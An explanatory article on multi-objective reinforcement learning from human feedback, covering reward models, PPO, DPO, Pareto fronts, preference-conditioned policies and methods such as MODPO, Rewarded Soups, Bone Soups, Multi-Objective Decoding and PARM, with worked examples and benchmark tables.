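# Training One Language Model to Serve Many Trade-offs: Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with a Preference-Conditioned Policy

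## Background: reward models, trade-offs and the Pareto front

Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model towards several goals at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. These goals often conflict. For example, a more thorough answer to a dangerous question is less safe, and a joke takes up space that could have gone to information. Ordinary training fixes one balance before release, so every user gets the same one. A newer group of methods trains a single model that takes the desired balance as input, in the form of a few numbers that can change with each request.

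Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give an example from a model of this kind. The same parameters produced three responses to the prompt "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?", and only the weights, written as numbers before the question, changed. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese and some larger game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added that the user should check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

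### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Multi-objective training builds on a single-goal procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. Next they have that model write two responses to each prompt, ask people which one they prefer, and fit a second network, the reward model, to the choices. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which uses parameters $\theta$ to assign a probability to each response $y$ given the prompt $x$.

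In an invented example, a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and there are four possible responses. A gives complete instructions with no safety warnings. B gives most of the instructions and explains what protective clothing to wear. C is a vaguer version of B. D only advises calling a professional. A reward model for helpfulness scores them 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1.

Reward models get such scores from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, the response that a person preferred ($y_w$) and the response that the person rejected ($y_l$). To get from choices to scores, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

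$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. With the scores above, people comparing A and D for helpfulness would pick A about 71% of the time. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

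$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Training on each pair widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, especially when the current scores rank them in the wrong order. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, and reward scores have no natural zero. The scores are also only estimates, and a badly trained reward model can greatly affect what the policy learns, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

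In the last phase the policy has to raise its reward without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the fine-tuned model from the first phase. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like the ones in its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

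This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give any of the four answers about the wasps, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The best policy for helpfulness then gives A 76% of the time, B 17%, C 6% and D 1%. If $\beta$ is 1, the probabilities are much closer together, at 36%, 27%, 22% and 15%. A response that the reference model would never give still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

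For a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, so the formula takes too much computation to use directly. Developers approximate the solution in one of two main ways.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested on simulated robots and Atari games, works by trial and error. The model writes responses and the reward model scores them. Each token then gets an advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$, which is roughly how much better the outcome was than a second, learned function had predicted (the value function). Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The probability ratio $\rho_t$ records the change: it is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote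 the response. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20%, or lowering a bad token's by more than 20%, doesn't improve the objective further. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. If a bad token has become 50% more likely, for example, the update pushes its probability back down. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with $\epsilon$ at 0.2. When they replaced clipping with a KL penalty on each update, the best average was 0.74. In RLHF, clipping limits each update, and a separate KL penalty limits the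 total distance from the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

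$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For each preference pair, DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger step when the policy ranks them the wrong way round. This weighting seems necessary, since a naive version without it could make the model degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

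Both methods are usually paired with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA and loaded the model at 8-bit precision to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

### Several rewards at once

A policy optimized only for helpfulness gives response A, the instructions without any caution, about three times in four. The obvious remedy is to add a second reward model for harmlessness. Each response then has a reward vector, a list with one score per objective. With hypothetical harmlessness scores, the vectors in the order (helpful, harmless) are A (1.0, 0.1), B (0.7, 0.7), C (0.5, 0.6) and D (0.1, 1.0).

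Real reward models also show the kind of conflict seen between A and D, though its strength depends heavily on the pair of objectives. Lee and colleagues took responses from a model not yet optimised for either helpfulness or harmlessness and checked how often a reward model for each goal ranked two responses in the same order. Unrelated scores would give matching rankings half the time. On both of their dialogue datasets, the rankings matched for about 26% of pairs, so the more helpful response was usually the less harmless one. Rankings for humour and helpfulness matched for 36 to 38% of pairs. Rankings for the quality and the faithfulness of summaries matched for about 44%, which is close to chance.

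Two scores per response do not give a single ranking, but some responses are still clearly better than others. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C because it scores higher on both objectives (0.7 against 0.5, and 0.7 against 0.6), so no user has a reason to choose C, whatever balance they want. None of A, B and D dominates another, because among them higher helpfulness comes with lower harmlessness. These three form the Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can be improved without worsening another.

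Research on language models applies the same definition to whole policies. Each point on the front is then a vector of one policy's average rewards over many prompts, with one average per objective. One policy dominates another if its average is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, even if it does worse on particular prompts.

Choosing among the points of a front takes further information, and the preference vector supplies it. This is a list of non-negative numbers, one per objective, that add up to one. The preference simplex is the set of all such lists. For two objectives it is the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and for three it is a triangle with one objective at each corner. The usual way to apply a preference vector $\mathbf{w}$ is linear scalarization, which turns the reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ into a single number by taking the weighted sum:

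$$\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_M r_M(x,y)$$

For the four responses the sums come out as follows, with the weight on helpfulness first.

| Response | Reward vector | Sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Sum at (0.8, 0.2) | Sum at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| B | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| D | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

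B wins at equal weights. If $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, A scores $w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.9w$, while B scores 0.7 at any weights. A therefore beats B when $0.9w > 0.6$, or $w > 2/3$. By the same arithmetic, D wins when $w < 1/3$. B wins between these two points, so the weights can change considerably without changing which response is best.

C never has the highest weighted sum, and no dominated response can have it when every weight is above zero. The response that dominates it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, so its weighted sum is higher. Lee and colleagues point out that this argument fails at the corners of the simplex. If harmlessness has a weight of zero, a response scoring (1.0, 0.0) ties with A, even though A dominates it. A point on the front that maximises some weighted sum is called a supported point. A, B and D are all supported, but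 some fronts also contain points that do not maximise any weighted sum.

Linear scalarization has an important practical advantage. It gives back a single number, so the whole RLHF procedure carries over with $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}$ in place of $r$. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the multi-objective problem in exactly this form, KL penalty included, and the exact solution changes accordingly:

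$$\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

At equal weights, with $\beta$ at 0.2 and the four responses equally likely under the reference model, this policy gives B about 41% of the time and each of the others just under 20%. Its average reward vector is about (0.60, 0.62), which is worse on both rewards than always giving B. The KL penalty keeps even a perfectly trained policy somewhat inside the front, and it leaves the dominated response C as common as A and D. A smaller $\beta$ narrows the gap but makes the policy rely more heavily on the reward models.

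### One policy for every preference vector

Each preference vector has its own best policy, so Zhou and colleagues aim for a front of separate language models, one for each vector. A preference-conditioned policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{w})$, replaces these models with a single model that takes both the prompt and the preference vector as input. Its response probabilities depend on both. The simplest way to supply the vector is in words, as in the hunting example, where a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" came before the question. Other designs use special tokens or build the vector into the model's parameters.

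Training such a policy requires an objective that covers all preference vectors together. The usual choice is the expected weighted return,

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim p}\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \mathbf{w})}\big[\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y)\big]$$

where $p$ is the preference distribution, the probability distribution from which training draws its preference vectors. (In practice the KL penalty is there as well.) The procedure follows the formula quite literally. For each prompt in a batch, the training program draws a preference vector, puts it into the model's input, samples a response, obtains one score per reward model and computes the weighted sum. PPO or a similar algorithm then updates the shared parameters.

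The wasp example shows why this rewards a policy for using the preference vector. Suppose $p$ is uniform over the simplex and ignore the KL penalty. A policy that always gives B, whatever the preference vector, earns 0.70 on average. A policy that gives D below one third, B in the middle and A above two thirds earns an average of 0.70 in the middle third and 0.85 in the outer two, or 0.80 overall. No other way of choosing among the four responses does better. In general, a model that matched the best result at every preference vector would maximise the expected weighted return under any distribution that covers the whole simplex. Real models fall short because all preference vectors share the same parameters and training budget. Improvement at frequently sampled vectors counts for more than improvement at rare ones.

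The preference distribution is often a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_m$ per objective, and its density is

$$p(\mathbf{w}) \propto \prod_{m=1}^{M} w_m^{\alpha_m - 1}$$

If every $\alpha_m$ is 1, the exponents are zero and all preference vectors are equally likely. Values below 1 concentrate the draws near the corners and edges, where one objective has most of the weight, while values above 1 concentrate them around the centre. If the parameters are unequal, objectives with larger parameters get more weight on average, since the average weight on objective $m$ is $\alpha_m$ divided by the sum of all the parameters.

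Small changes to these parameters alter which preference weights the model mostly trains on. In the wasp example, A or D is the right answer when helpfulness has more than two thirds or less than one third of the weight, and B is correct in between. About 78% of draws from a Dirichlet distribution fall in the two outer regions when both parameters are 0.5, compared with 67% when both are 1 and 29% when both are 5. With both at 5, the model would therefore train mostly on cases where B is correct. Lee and colleagues found that the best setting differs from one pair of objectives to another. Some methods use a fixed list of weights instead. He and colleagues, for example, train on eleven evenly spaced preference vectors from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

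Lee and colleagues trace preference conditioning to multi-objective reinforcement learning, where researchers had long distinguished between finding one policy for a known preference and finding a set of policies that covers all preferences. Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli (2011), in *Multi-objective fitted Q-iteration*, added the preference weights to the inputs of the function that estimates long-run reward, so that a single training run could approximate the whole front. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning. Navon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, covered the preference space with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's parameters. Conditioning never became the default in multi-objective reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues (2025) went back to training a population of policies, arguing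 that conditioning works poorly as the number of objectives and the complexity of the environment grow. Lee and colleagues argue that conditioning suits language models better, because a model that follows instructions can already change its behaviour in response to a preference stated in the prompt. Their own results suggest that this ability is weak without further training. Given the same prompts, the base model barely changed its responses, while a trained policy covered four to five times the range, even on a pair of objectives it had not been trained on.

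### Measuring a front and the control over it

The experiments repeatedly use two measures. The first, hypervolume, is the size of the region of reward space that a set of results dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives, each result spans a rectangle from the reference point to its scores, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. If the reference point is the origin, B's rectangle has an area of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A adds a strip 0.3 wide and 0.1 high on the right, and D adds a strip of the same size on top, so the hypervolume of A, B and D is 0.49 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.55. C would add nothing because it lies inside B's rectangle.

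A larger hypervolume can come from better results or from a wider spread, and the number does not distinguish the two. It also depends on the reference point, and reward scores have no natural zero to serve as one. With the origin as the reference point, removing B cuts the hypervolume from 0.55 to 0.19, a loss of about two thirds. With (−1, −1), the same removal cuts it from 3.55 to 3.19, a loss of about a tenth. Lee and colleagues place their reference point slightly below the worst scores of any method in the comparison, while He and colleagues use (−3, −3) in one test. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not on a common scale.

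Hypervolume also leaves out which preference vector led to which result. A policy that gave A to users who asked for harmlessness and D to users who asked for helpfulness would still reach 0.55. Steerability, meaning how reliably the rewards change in the direction asked for when the preference vector changes, needs a measure of its own. He and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the results with the order of the preference vectors:

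$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,n(n-1)}$$

$N_c$ is the number of pairs among the $n$ results in which the two orders match, and $N_d$ is the number in which they are opposite. For example, a policy that answers D, B and A for preference vectors with helpfulness at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has helpfulness scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0. All three pairs are in the right order, so tau is 1. If the last two answers swap places, two pairs match and one does not, so tau falls to one third. A complete reversal gives −1. To take both objectives into account, He and colleagues rank each result by its angle from a fixed reference point, which shows how much the result favours one objective over the other.

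Kendall's tau has limitations too. A policy that answered D, C and A would also get a perfect score, although C is a dominated response. A policy whose helpfulness rose only from 0.70 to 0.71 to 0.72 would get a perfect score as well, although no user would notice the change.

A robotics study shows that a policy can cover the trade-offs better and still give less precise control over individual objectives. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to walk under a preference vector over five aspects of style, such as energy use and step width, and varied the stage of PPO at which the objectives merge into one signal. In one of their two simulation frameworks, merging the rewards gave about three times the hypervolume of merging at later stages (0.316 against 0.103 to 0.109). But it gave less precise control. When the weight on one aspect changed,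 the response in that aspect was 1.6 times the average disturbance in the others, against 2.0 to 2.2 times for later merging. In the second framework, later merging gave both the larger hypervolume and the more precise control.

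## Separate training runs, merged experts and mixed predictions

A developer can offer many trade-offs without a preference-conditioned policy by combining the objectives in the reward before training, in the parameters after training, or in the predictions as the model generates text. Most of these approaches are older than the conditioned policies meant to replace them, and the resources they require depend on the number of objectives ($M$) and the number of preference vectors the developer wants to serve ($N$).

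### One training run per preference vector

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) fixes a preference vector, runs PPO on the weighted sum of the rewards, and starts again for the next vector. Serving $N$ vectors takes $N$ runs and $N$ stored models. $N$ grows quickly with the number of objectives, since a grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, training one model per preference took about ten times the GPU hours of their single conditioned model. But each MORLHF model trains on exactly the reward mixture it will serve, so later work often compares its methods with MORLHF.

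Zhou and colleagues keep the plan of one model per vector but replace PPO with a DPO-style loss. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), needs preference pairs for one objective, $k$, and reward models for the others. Its derivation starts, like DPO's, from the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, solved for the reward:

$$\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

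The left side is a sum over all objectives, while the preference pairs reflect only objective $k$. Moving the other objectives to the right and dividing by $w_k$ isolates it:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j r_j(x,y)\right)$$

The Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two such rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels as before. This leaves the loss

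$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{w_k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - m\right)\right]$$

with the margin

$$m = \frac{1}{w_k} \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \big(r_j(x,y_w) - r_j(x,y_l)\big)$$

The margin measures how much better the preferred response is on all the other objectives. In the wasp example, people comparing A (full instructions) with D (call a professional) for helpfulness might prefer A. A is 0.9 more helpful and 0.9 less harmless, so at equal weights the margin is −0.9. Over many such comparisons, the loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals the helpfulness gap of 0.9. Subtracting the margin already contributes 0.9, so the policy terms should contribute nothing and training should not shift the model towards either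 answer. This is correct because both answers have a weighted sum of 0.55. At weights of (0.8, 0.2), the margin shrinks to −0.225, and training pushes the model towards A.

Each MODPO run takes about as much computation as an ordinary DPO run, and runs for different preference vectors can share the reward models for the margin. Zhou and colleagues report that the total is a third of the computation MORLHF needs. On 10,000 question-and-answer pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, MODPO's fronts were at least as good as MORLHF's. But MODPO needs a separate model for every preference vector. The formula also divides by $w_k$, so it fails when the objective with the preference pairs has zero weight.

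### Averaging the parameters of experts

Training one model per objective cuts the number of runs from $N$ to $M$. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune $M$ copies of the same model, each on a single reward. For a user with preference vector $\mathbf{w}$, they then average the parameters of these experts:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \theta^{(m)}$$

With weights of (0.7, 0.3), every parameter of the merged model is 70% of its value in the first expert plus 30% of its value in the second. The merged model runs as fast as a single expert. A new preference vector requires averaging the parameters again, but no further training.

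It isn't obvious that this should work, since a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Averaging networks trained from scratch generally fails. The method relies on linear mode connectivity, which Rame and colleagues define for several rewards as follows. For every objective $k$ and every set of non-negative coefficients $\lambda_m$ that add up to one,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_m \lambda_m \theta^{(m)}\Big) \;\geq\; \sum_m \lambda_m R_k\big(\theta^{(m)}\big)$$

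where $R_k(\theta)$ is the average reward of the model with parameters $\theta$. In words, the merged model scores at least as well on each objective as the weighted average of the experts' scores. The explanation seems to be that fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model leaves the experts close together in parameter space. This is an empirical finding, and Rame and colleagues say plainly that it has no full theoretical guarantee.

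Even when linear mode connectivity holds, the merged model may not be on the Pareto front. Suppose one expert always gives A, with rewards (1.0, 0.1), and the other always gives D, with (0.1, 1.0). The condition requires an equal merge of the two to score at least 0.55 on both objectives. B scores 0.7 on both, so the merged model can meet the condition and still score well below the best result. Rame and colleagues therefore add a stronger hypothesis, that the merged models trace out the front, and test it by comparing them with MORLHF.

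The main language experiment in Rewarded Soups used LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The paper trained two experts with PPO to summarise text, one on a reward model for completeness and one on a reward model for factual accuracy. It then varied the merging coefficient from 0 to 1 and compared the results with a series of MORLHF runs, each trained on its own mixture of the two rewards. The two fronts had similar shapes. The paper measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike with the usual hypervolume. On news articles, Rewarded Soups scored 0.367 and MORLHF 0.340. On Reddit posts, Rewarded Soups scored 1.176 and MORLHF 1.186. Two training runs therefore came within 8% of a whole series on news and did slightly better on Reddit, which is a strong result for 2023. However, the experiment covers only two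 objectives, and the same reward models both trained and scored the experts.

Theory gives less support. Rame and colleagues prove that merging is close to optimal when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters, under a further condition on their curvature. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show how large the remaining gap can be. They take a "model" with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards

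$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The first expert ends up at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), so their equal average is (2, 0). The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), because the second reward is four times as sensitive to $y$, which pulls the best value of $y$ closer to that reward's optimum. The average reward is −3.5 at the merged point and −2.6 at the best one. The merged point isn't the best choice for any other user either, because its rewards are (−2, −5) and the best point for weights of (0.7, 0.3) improves both, to about (−1.96, −4.13).

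Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that under the usual KL penalty, sometimes no average of the experts' weights can produce the optimal policy. They prove this by constructing such a case, which doesn't show how common the problem is in real language models. They also describe a simple way averaging can fail. An attention layer depends on the product of its query and key matrices, so reversing the sign of both leaves an expert's behavior unchanged. But if that expert is then averaged with one whose signs were not reversed, the matrices partly cancel. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point makes such a reversal unlikely.

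### Training experts on mixtures

The remedy in Bone Soups is to train the experts on mixtures from the start. Each expert gets one dominant objective with a share $b$ of the weight, and the other objectives split the rest equally. For two objectives and $b = 0.8$, the experts train at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The columns of a matrix record these mixtures:

$$\mathbf{B} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

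The preference vector can no longer serve directly as the merging coefficients. A user who asks for (0.8, 0.2) should get the first expert unchanged, not a blend with 20% of the second. Xie and colleagues therefore look for the coefficients $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ that combine the training mixtures into the requested one, $\mathbf{B}\boldsymbol{\lambda} = \mathbf{w}$, which gives

$$\boldsymbol{\lambda} = \mathbf{B}^{-1}\mathbf{w}$$

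The coefficients are (1, 0) for (0.8, 0.2) and about (0.83, 0.17) for (0.7, 0.3). For (1, 0) they are (1.33, −0.33), so the merged model lies beyond the first expert, on the side away from the second. Linear mode connectivity covers only non-negative coefficients, so it does not apply to such points.

In the two-parameter example, experts trained at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) average to about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point. With real models, choosing the dominant share is a compromise. If it is close to 1, the method becomes Rewarded Soups, and if it is too low, the experts become so similar that merging them gives little control. The share affects the results, and Xie and colleagues choose it by trying 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in runs a fifth of the normal length and keeping the value with the largest hypervolume. They also move each merged model somewhat further from the starting model,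 by an amount tuned on validation data.

With Llama-2 7B as the base model, Bone Soups reached a hypervolume of 1.24 on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for Rewarded Soups. The gap was larger on summaries, where Bone Soups reached 1.12 and Rewarded Soups 0.61, though Rewards-in-Context, a prompt-conditioned method, reached 1.23 with poorer control. On question answering with a smaller model, Bone Soups even appeared to beat MORLHF on factuality and relevance, with a hypervolume of 0.35 compared with 0.27. This comparison is weak because the MORLHF front had two points and the Bone Soups front had eleven, and extra points alone can raise hypervolume. Automatic evaluators produced all these scores.

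Another way to improve the middle of the front is to put an extra expert there. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) describes a method that extracts experts from existing models and routes between them according to the preference vector. For two objectives, the method uses three LoRA experts, one for each objective and one for the equal mixture, plus a "router expert". For three objectives, it uses four LoRA experts and a router expert placed at (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). For five, it uses six LoRA experts and one router expert. The number of experts therefore grows with the number of objectives, not the number of preference vectors.

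### Mixing predictions while writing

One can also keep the experts separate and combine their predictions at every token. Rame and colleagues found that this worked better than averaging parameters in one of their image-captioning tests, but with two experts it doubled the computation needed to run the model. Shi and colleagues developed the idea into Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD), a method for language models, and derived its combination rule from the KL-penalised optimum.

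If the expert for objective $m$ is exactly optimal for its reward, then $\pi_m \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r_m/\beta)$, and so $\exp(r_m/\beta) \propto \pi_m/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy that the user wants is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}/\beta)$. Substituting the experts for the rewards gives

$$\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \prod_{m=1}^{M} \left(\frac{\pi_m(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_m} = \; \prod_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m(y \mid x)^{w_m}$$

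The reference model cancels out of the rule because the weights add up to one. The rule doesn't use a reward model either, so MOD can combine published models even when their reward models are not public.

In the wasp example with $\beta$ at 0.2, the helpfulness expert gives A 76% of the time and B 17%, while the harmlessness expert gives D 73% of the time and B 16%. Averaging these probabilities would produce A or D three times out of four. Multiplying them with equal weights and rescaling gives exactly the optimal policy for equal weights, in which B is the most likely answer at 41%. Multiplication favors responses that have a reasonable probability under both experts, and B is the only one that does.

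The rule is exact for complete responses if every expert is optimal and all share the same reference model and $\beta$. MOD, however, generates text one token at a time, each time adding the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities. This can go wrong when two experts favour the same opening words but disagree about everything after them, because the product is high for the opening but low for every continuation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower quality. For imperfect experts, they prove that the loss, measured on complete responses, is at most $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest gap between an expert's log-probability for a response and the ideal one, and $C$ limits how far the experts and their ideal versions are from the reference model. Because $L$ is set by the worst response, the guarantee is probably loose for long texts.

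Shi and colleagues reported that MOD, using experts built from Llama-2 7B, achieved 12.8% more overall reward than Rewarded Soups when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally. Reward scores have no natural zero, so the size of this gain means little, though MOD did score higher. MORLHF did better than MOD on the trade-off between harmlessness and humour.

Their largest experiment, also from 2024, used standard benchmarks instead of reward scores. It combined three versions of Tülu 2, an open model family: a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for code and two 13-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, one for safety and one for general response quality. MOD requires the models to share a vocabulary but not an architecture, so unlike parameter averaging, it can combine models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues tried three untuned weightings of the models. The table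 shows two, each in the order code, safety, quality.

| Model or weights | General reasoning | Maths | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| MOD (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

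With three quarters of the weight on the code model, the combination beat that model on every score. Equal weights gave the best reasoning score but a lower coding score than any of the three models alone. The weights therefore affect the result, but a user can't predict from them how a given skill will change. The derivation also doesn't strictly apply here, since the models differ in size and one never went through reward training.

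MOD also accepts negative weights. When Shi and colleagues set the weights to 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. Merging the models' parameters with the same weights produced only a single repeated word. Someone can therefore use a model trained to be safe to help make a harmful one, without training an unsafe model.

### Steering a frozen model with a small reward model

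MOD runs all $M$ experts for every token, and each expert must be fine-tuned separately. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the large language model unchanged and trains one small reward model, so the reward model, rather than the policy, takes the preference vector as input.

An ordinary reward model scores only finished responses, which is too late to guide the next word. The preference-aware autoregressive reward model (PARM) is itself a language model, and its reward for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens. Putting this reward into the exact solution, and again working token by token, gives the rule

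$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \; \pi_{\theta(\mathbf{w})}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

The frozen model $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ assigns probabilities to the next token $y_t$ given the text so far, $y_{<t}$, and the reward model raises or lowers them. A modified form of LoRA conditions the reward model on the preference vector. Ordinary LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and PARM inserts a small square matrix between them. One part of this square matrix is the same for every user, and a linear layer computes the other part from the preference vector. In the experiments, the computed part has only 16 entries per adapted weight matrix. Each training step draws a preference vector, computes a loss on preference pairs for every objective, and minimises the weighted sum of the losses.

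Lin and colleagues tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B as the frozen model. They measured hypervolume and the average weighted reward. The weighted reward uses the weights requested each time, so giving users the wrong trade-off lowers the score.

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| Multi-Objective Decoding | 90.0 | 2.15 |
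| GenARM (one reward model per objective) | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 |

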